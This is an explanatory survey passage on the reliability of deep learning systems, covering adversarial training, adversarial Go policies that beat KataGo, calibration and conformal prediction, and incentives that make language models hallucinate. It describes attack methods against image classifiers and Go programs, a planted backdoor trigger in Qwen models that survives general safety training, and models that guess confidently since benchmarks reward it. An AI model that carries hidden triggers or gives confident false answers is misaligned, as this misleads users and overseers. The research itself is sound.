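Larger models, more data and training on failures all make deep learning systems fail less often, but none has produced a system whose remaining failures people can predict or bound. Training on failures works well against those failures but much less well against new variants of them. Scale makes ordinary mistakes rarer, but it has been a slow and expensive defence against deliberately altered inputs.

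### Training against an attacker

Researchers often study adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. Attackers are usually allowed to change each number by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, which people seldom notice.

Such small changes can add up. Suppose a network's score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. If each number moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.09. An attacker who knows the weights could make every change push the score in the same direction, moving it by 4.8, or 55 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small input changes roughly as such a sum would.

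Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training process. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as a contest between the network and an attacker. Training looks for weights θ that make

(1/n) × Σ max_δ loss(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

small, where δ is an alteration within the 8/255 limit. The maximum picks the most harmful alteration of each image, and training then minimises the loss on the altered images.

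A training step begins with a random δ for each image. The software calculates how the loss depends on each of the image's numbers and moves each one a little in the direction that raises the loss:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇_δ loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)))

where "clip" cuts any change larger than 8/255 back to the limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use α = 2/255 and repeat this ten times, which makes training about nine times as expensive. Only then does the software update the weights, using the altered images:

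θ ← θ − η × average of ∇_θ loss(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

where η sets the size of the step.

This objective only partly removes the problem with averages. It counts the worst case within a small region around each training image, but it still averages over images, so a rare kind of image has as little influence as before. The search for δ is also approximate and can miss the worst alteration.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

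*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns in the data that people cannot see. These patterns predict the right answer well, so ordinary training rewards a network for using them, but a tiny change to the input can reverse them.

To test this, the group altered images until a network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". New networks trained on these apparently mislabelled images could still classify ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained something that also distinguishes real cats. The group also built a dataset containing mainly the sturdier patterns, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack.

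Fragile patterns may not explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights and do not depend on fragile patterns. Retraining might remove these blind spots, or at least move them, but training on the same data encourages any network to learn the same fragile patterns.

If these patterns help with ordinary images, giving them up should lower accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that it does in a simple setting. In a version from the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong clue that matches the label 90% of the time. It also has many weak clues, say 10,000, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

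A weak clue is almost useless alone, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average is practically always right. An attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.2 can turn an average of 0.1 into −0.1, and a classifier that relies on the weak clues is then practically always wrong. The same shift cannot reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that relies on that clue is right 90% of the time with or without an attack, but it gives up the almost perfect ordinary accuracy that the weak clues allow.

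Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images are different. In the standard image datasets they measured, images of different classes lie well apart. If two classes are at least 2r apart, a rule that assigns each point to the class of the nearest image gives the same answer when an image moves by less than r. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, and Yang and colleagues blame the trade-off on training methods that produce functions that generalise poorly or are not smooth enough.

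The reply refutes the claim that the trade-off is inevitable for such images, but it does not show how to find the classifier from a limited number of examples. In practice, the loss of accuracy is still large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust image classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Two were about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

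### Where CIFAR-10 stands

The RobustBench leaderboard tests networks with a standard set of attacks and lowers a score when somebody finds a stronger one.

| | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best robust network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| People (rough estimate) | | 90.46% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues as the most robust. Its nearest rival initially scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attack images made against a related network. A robustness score is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower. According to Bunzel, the best ordinary networks get 99.5% of unaltered images right, so the most robust network is still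 almost six points less accurate on those images.

The human figure comes from three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team. These three looked only at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network, and the team assumed they would have got the other 7,371 right. The comparison also favours the three people because nobody designed alterations to fool them.

In 727 of the images, the alteration had made the original object unrecognisable or replaced it with another, so a network marked wrong on one of them may have correctly described what is there. Leaving these images out raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

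Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve flattens near 90%, about the level of the human estimate. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over 10^21, so closing the gap would take up to a billion times as much computing.

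An extrapolation across nine powers of ten could easily be wrong, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. Methods can matter a lot, since the group itself beat the previous record holder by balancing network size and data better, using a network less than a third as large and no more computation for training. Still, the estimate makes it implausible that scaling up the current method alone will close the gap.

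### Go programs that lose to weak players

A system can be far better than any person at a task and still be fooled. The board game Go is a good test because the best programs are superhuman, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and robustness need not come at the expense of ordinary skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, even though it plays so badly that amateurs can defeat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly considers safe until the opponent captures it. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help.

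*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained such rings. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

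They then trained new opponents against each defended program. The table gives the number of positions the program could examine before each move. KataGo is superhuman when it can examine 64.

| Defence | New opponent's strategy | Positions examined | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Getting the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
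| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against opponents the program had trained against. KataGo with practice positions never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds the program beat all earlier attackers almost every time. But to a person the new rings look like minor variations of the old ones and are no harder to handle. The program had trained on many examples without learning the general rule an amateur can pick up from a short explanation.

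New attacks also took little computing. Training the opponent that exploited the gift of two stones took 6% of the computing used to train its victim, and the separately trained opponent took less than 5%. The nine rounds did make attacks harder, and the separately trained opponent won only 4% of games when the program could examine 4,096 positions.

The transformer experiment suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is that a program trained only by playing against itself rarely meets such positions. Other researchers have combined the two network designs, and *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests one such hybrid against the ring-building attacker. Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable. A test against an existing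 attacker is weak evidence, because two of the three defences passed it almost perfectly and then lost to new opponents.

Training on failures has the same limit for images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs and trained networks on these images. The networks generalised to new shapes but not to new colours. Six people who tried a similar task averaged over 93% accuracy, even with the strongest pattern.

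### How much data and how many weights?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical reason why robustness needs more data than accuracy. It studies two classes that differ slightly in each of many measurements. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements, each averaging either +1 or −1 for one class and the opposite for the other, with noise of standard deviation 6. A program can classify a new case by checking whether it is closer to a single labelled example or to that example with every sign flipped. This gets about 99.7% of new cases right.

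If an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.5, the program gets almost every case wrong with the single template, because the template is so noisy that the attacker can exploit its errors. If the program averages 16 examples into a cleaner template, it gets more than 99% right under the same attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that in their model every learning method needs extra examples to resist the attack, and that the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements. They also describe a different kind of data for which extra examples aren't needed, so the result depends on the problem.

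Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive a similar requirement for size. A network with about as many weights as training examples can usually fit them all. But if the labels contain some noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise allows, its sensitivity (the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in input) must be at least about

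√(n × d / p)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, and p the number of weights. Constants and slowly growing factors are left out, and the theorem also requires reasonable limits on the weights and the data.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each:

| Weights | Minimum sensitivity, roughly |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
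| 150 million | 1 |

By this estimate, fitting the data smoothly takes about 3,000 times as many weights as just fitting it. This is a good argument for large networks, but size is necessary, not sufficient. The previous CIFAR-10 record holder had 267 million weights and still failed on 29% of attacked images. It had also learned from 50 million artificial images, for which the formula requires 150 billion weights. The true requirement is probably lower, because realistic images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could.

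Larger networks cope better with visible changes to images, such as blur, overlaid patterns and different artistic styles. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models and measured how often such changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models tended to have more training data, so these estimates do not cleanly separate the two effects. If 3.2 points is about right, halving a failure rate of 20% with data alone would take more than a thousand times as much data. The best model, with a failure rate of 10.3%, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of those used for some other models.

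### Larger language models

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The larger models gave more right answers overall. But they improved most on hard questions and still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users could not identify a level of difficulty at which they could trust the models. The newer models also declined fewer questions and instead gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers often accepted.

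The models in that paper are now several generations old. Judging by newer models' results on school arithmetic and Humanity's First Exam, errors on easy questions have become much rarer, and the Princeton study found better calibration. These results do not fit the claim that larger models become less reliable. Zhou and colleagues' more specific finding has held up better, because even the best models still sometimes make mistakes on tasks that almost anyone can do.

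### Rewarding success on checkable tasks

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This works for mathematics, code and other tasks whose results software can check.

RL could improve consistency even if it taught a model nothing new. Suppose a model solves a problem half of the time, and RL raises this to 90%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) hardly changes, because it was already 99.6%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8) rises from 0.4% to 43%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that RL-trained models only use lines of reasoning that the original model could produce, and that they can solve a narrower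 range of problems. For a user who gets one attempt, the added consistency may be worth the narrower range.

Other experiments find that RL also widens the range of problems a model can solve. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a gain of about 10% on programming problems even when each model gets 1,024 attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that RL lets agents solve new tasks, but the advantage shrinks, disappears or reverses when they have fewer turns.

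*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight answers per problem. It measures how much of each gain came from finishing within the length limit, from being right more often once finished, and from problems that the original model had answered wrongly all eight times.

Before RL, 16 of the 20 models already finished nearly all their answers within the limit used during RL. After RL, all 16 were more accurate on the physics problems they finished, which raised their scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Finishing more problems added almost nothing. The RL had used mostly mathematics, so some of the benefit carried over to physics. For the other four models, most of the average gain came from finishing more answers within the limit.

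Yang does not report pass^k, but results from coding agents allow a rough check of consistency. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives pass@1 and pass@8 before and after RL. Dividing pass@1 by pass@8 estimates how often an agent succeeds on the tasks it solves at least once in eight attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | Success rate on tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, before RL | 35.2% | 51.1% | 69% |
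| Main test, after RL | 43.0% | 60.7% | 71% |
| Separate, harder test, before RL | 15.7% | 19.6% | 80% |
| Separate, harder test, after RL | 20.2% | 22.8% | 89% |

On the main test, the agent mostly learned to solve more tasks and hardly became more dependable on those it could solve, though it became clearly more dependable on the harder test. Newly solved tasks probably have low success rates and pull the average down, so the ratio may understate improvement on tasks the agent could solve before. RL that rewarded only correct code raised pass@1 on the main test to 39.6%, and the rest of the gain came from also rewarding how well the agent checked its own work.

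Most direct measurements of pass^k come from training methods other than RL. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) reports higher pass^k after training on artificial conversations in which an assistant uses tools. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained on worked examples succeeded on 81.6% of single attempts at retail tasks, but it succeeded on all four of four attempts only 56.1% of the time. That is closer to the 44% expected if errors were random than to the 81.6% expected if the same tasks always failed, so plenty of inconsistency remains for RL to remove. It is still unclear whether RL does so on customer-service tasks.

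### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computing when it answers. Some of the advantage of RL disappears when the original model can generate more text. On problems where RL helped the model finish within about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), Yang found that the original model scored 44% at that limit and the RL-trained model scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the original model scored 80%.

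Longer reasoning can also help against attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave two early reasoning models more time to reason, without adversarial training for the purpose. Many attacks succeeded less often, in some cases almost never, though there were important exceptions.

In Go, examining eight times as many positions cut one opponent's win rate against the program from 81% to 4%, but other opponents still won about half their games or more when the program examined 65,536 positions. Looking further ahead helps if the program then recognises the danger, but helps less if it misjudges the positions it reaches. Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a language model's remaining errors more predictable either. In the hot-mess experiments, the random share of those errors grew as the reasoning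 got longer.

### Failures that shrink and failures that move

Some failures become rarer with scale even on new tests, including errors on ordinary questions and blurred photographs. Others seem to disappear because training has covered the test, and they return when someone changes the shape of a ring in Go or the colour of a pattern. The error rate on a fixed test can fall in either case, so researchers need new tests to distinguish the two.

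A larger model can fail less often in one way and more often in another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a comparison of two Qwen models that take images and text, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 72 billion. The larger model relied on language cues instead of the image in 4.7% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the smaller. But the rate of "visual sycophancy", which means going along with the user at the expense of what the image shows, rose from 72.4% in the smaller model to 95.3% in the larger. Averaging the two failure rates for each model would hide most of this change.

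Canale also estimates how much more computing a repair needs as models grow. In small text classifiers, the computing needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% grew as the 0.6 power of the number of weights, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The computing needed for the original training grew faster. This is good news for defenders, but it holds for one kind of attack at a fixed target, and Canale cites evidence that extra computing helps attackers more than it helps adversarial training.

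In another experiment, Canale planted a hidden fault in Qwen models of five sizes that made them behave badly when the input contained a particular trigger. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the fault. General safety training that did not include the trigger left the fault in place at four of the five sizes, so the difficulty of the repair depended mainly on whether the trainer knew the trigger.

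## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A system can often tell when it is likely to be wrong, though no method catches every error. Its confidence scores usually give some indication of where it makes mistakes, and developers can use them to make it decline the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The guarantees behind these methods hold on average for inputs that resemble the developers' test data, not for any single case.

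### Two properties of a confidence score

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. To measure this, a tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and computes the expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

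Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

discrimination = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence) / (all pairs)

Ties usually count as half. This is the AUC from the pneumonia study, where 0.5 is chance.

A system can have one property without the other. Each of the three systems below is right 80% of the time. System X reports 80% confidence in every answer. System Y reports 95% confidence in three quarters of its answers and 35% in the rest, and each group of answers is right at exactly the reported rate. System Z reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 85% whenever it is wrong.

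| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Z | 0.21 | 1 | 0.15 |

X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. Z is badly overconfident when it is wrong, yet a user can catch all of its errors by rejecting every answer with confidence below 90%.

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to measure predictability. Recent agents have improved more in calibration than in discrimination, so a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean they have become better at identifying their own errors.

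Faulty answer keys distort these measures too. When the Princeton group removed the faulty airline tasks, predictability improved more than the other dimensions, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Better confidence scores

A classifier's last layer produces one score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

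p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

A neural network's output scores look like probabilities, but Klein (2025) warns in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* that they are uncalibrated, and that networks often give confident wrong answers to inputs unlike their training data.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Engineers divide all of a network's scores by a single number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples kept out of training. For instance, with two classes and scores of 4 and 0, softmax gives 98% confidence. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, T = 2.9 lowers the confidence to 80%.

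Temperature scaling doesn't change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so discrimination doesn't change. It can correct overconfidence on average, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong. The correction also may not hold on new kinds of data, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with eye-disease networks and an unfamiliar camera.

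An ensemble adds information about whether a prediction is likely to be wrong. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starts and average their probabilities. If five copies give a diagnosis probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%, the average is 68%, and the spread is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. The method works because of underspecification, which is a problem for anyone who uses a single copy.

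However, agreement within an ensemble doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If every copy has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, they will all give the same wrong answer. Ensembles also multiply the amount of computation needed. Klein describes a version that needs less, in which the copies share everything except the last layer and an extra term in training pushes their outputs apart. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, but it usually has to run many times with different random weights to produce one prediction.

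### Declining the doubtful cases

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, often passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold rises gives a risk–coverage curve.

System X has a risk of 20% at any coverage because it has no way to choose which cases to answer. System Y can answer the 75% of cases in which it is confident, with a risk of only 5%. It then declines 25 of every 100 cases, of which it would have gotten about 16 wrong and 9 right. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a wrong answer and on who handles the declined cases. Risk and coverage need to be considered together, because a system can reach zero risk by answering nothing. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026)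 therefore does not treat low coverage as a failure without also considering the risk.

With enough labelled examples not used for training or for choosing the threshold, a developer can put a statistical upper limit on the average risk over accepted cases. The limit holds only while new cases come from the same source as the examples, and it doesn't remove confident errors. For example, a model that reliably gets two sevenths of 84 wrong may assign that answer as much confidence as its correct ones, and then no useful threshold will remove it. For some problems, as we saw, no algorithm can flag all of its own errors.

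### Unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check the input before trusting the answer. A detector gives each input a familiarity score based on, for example, the network's highest softmax value, the agreement within an ensemble, or the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation. Engineers set a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of familiar inputs, and the system abstains when an input scores below it. The threshold fixes the rate of false alarms on familiar data, but how many unfamiliar inputs get through also depends on what those inputs are.

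Softmax values can be a poor guide to whether a network is likely to be wrong. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, prove that under a mild condition on the weights, such a network assigns some class a softmax value close to 1 if an input moves far enough in almost any direction.

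A ReLU network can assign high confidence to inputs far from its training data because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays within one piece, where the class scores change linearly and the gap between them keeps growing. Suppose the gap between two classes is half the size of the input. At size 2, the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At size 20, the gap is 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%, even though the training data contained nothing like this input.

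Pixel values have a fixed range, so photographs cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem does not determine how confident a network will be on realistic unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues also found that training a network to report low confidence on noise reduces overconfidence.

More generally, engineers cannot collect examples of everything unfamiliar. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that in several settings, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no learning method can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input. They also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, and argue that these hold in some practical cases. Detection is easier for a factory camera that sees only a known part or an empty conveyor belt than for a car camera that may see anything.

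Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. The pneumonia network coped with the unfamiliar hospital in Indiana, and the mistake on the juggling-ball problem involved ordinary school arithmetic.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee by returning a set of answers instead of one. Suppose an engineer wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time and has 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image, the engineer computes an error score, 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right class, and then sorts the scores. If the 90th smallest is 0.7, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.3 for a new image. If the network rates that image 50% cat, 35% dog and 15% fox, the system returns "cat or dog".

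The guarantee follows from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right class. This holds however good the network is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

But the 90% is an average over inputs. Suppose one case in ten is rare, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets omit the right answer for most patients with a rare disease. Averages cause the same problem in training. Engineers can calibrate separately for each group they can identify, but without further assumptions no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input.

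The new data must also resemble the calibration data. If rare cases rose from a tenth to a half of the total, coverage in this example would fall to 70% without any warning from the system. Finally, the guarantee holds only on average across all sets. If the system acts alone when a set contains one answer and refers the rest to a person, its error rate when acting alone can exceed 10%. It would be 12.5% if 80 of 100 sets contained one answer and all ten misses were among them.

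### Why language models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors with one argument about training and another about testing.

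The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The group turns the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. The test material is half valid statements from the training text and half false ones picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The group proves that

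rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares how much probability the model and the training text give to the accepted statements. It measures a weak form of miscalibration.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model that spreads its probability evenly gives each of the 365 dates 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, an error rate of 1/2. With |V| = 1 and δ = 0, the formula gives a false-statement rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model gives a wrong date 99.7% of the time.

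A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but its calibration error, δ, would be large because real text states many birthdays. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling some of its probabilities.

For facts that follow no pattern, the group derives a simpler estimate that builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of items seen once is a standard estimate of how often the next item will be new. A calibrated model produces new items at that rate without knowing the facts.

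The full theorem subtracts correction terms from the 20%. For a perfectly calibrated model, this leaves a minimum of about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million. The estimate also does not explain every invention, since models are notorious for inventing references even though books and papers get many mentions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, suggests that networks may be a poor way to store titles.

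*Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 framework defines truth only by the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 version instead separates valid statements from errors directly.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can also teach a model to abstain, but the model then loses the calibration it had after pretraining.

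### Tests that reward guessing

The second argument is about why later training has not solved the problem. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that guesses when unsure can gain points and never lose any. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that answer lower than a fair one with factual errors. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores.

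Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain.

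| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

The last row comes from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which put penalties of up to 100 points to 11 leading models.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores let us work out what this changed per 100 questions:

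| | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 |

All four models became more trustworthy but less accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the change. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same check improved every model's score at every penalty.

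Stating the rule did not by itself make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the extra check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Would better tests fix it?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that they would not, because the fault lies in the architecture. On this view, a language model represents which words go together but not whether the resulting statements are true. It cannot tell when to abstain, and it produces "I don't know" like any other phrase, in contexts that resemble those where the phrase appeared in its training data.

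An experiment in the *Nature* paper counts against the strong form of this claim. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. When told to guess, it declined almost none, but its correct answers rose only to 21.8%. So it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered under ordinary instructions, but on only about 9% of those it answered only when told to guess. Its abstentions may well be a learned pattern, but they were concentrated on questions it was more likely to get wrong. They were still far from a perfect signal, since more than half of the answers it gave under ordinary instructions were wrong.

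The same comparison shows the incentive problem. Under ordinary instructions, an older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and it would rank above GPT-5-mini on accuracy.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the incentive argument but points out that new scoring rules change training only where a benchmark is also used as training material. Otherwise, they can influence which models developers release, but not the rewards used in training. That seems right, and it suggests that developers should put the penalty into their training rewards as well.

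As Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask something. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tested systems that look up documents without telling them the scoring rule, then deducted 4 points per error, which is equivalent to expecting 80% confidence. This measured how cautious the products are as sold. Systems that look things up still need caution because a search can fail, and a test that gives nothing for abstaining still rewards a guess when it does.

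### How often the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from business, law, health and other fields, reports a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, rather than as a share of all answers. A separate net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

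On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy. The published figures allow a fuller comparison, if partial answers count as 0 in the net score:

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | about 5 | about 22 |
| Partial or no answer | about 37 | about 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
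| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

When Claude Fable 5.1 didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually gave no answer. Gemini gave about nine fewer right answers than Claude and 17 fewer wrong ones. Claude would be the better choice for someone who considers a wrong answer less than about half as bad as a right answer is good. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude close to 0.

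Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not in the top three for net score, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Its users get very few false statements but many non-answers.

The best models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as the Gemini 2.5 models. The benchmark has since dropped questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 11% or 4%. Google's models evidently learned to abstain within a year.

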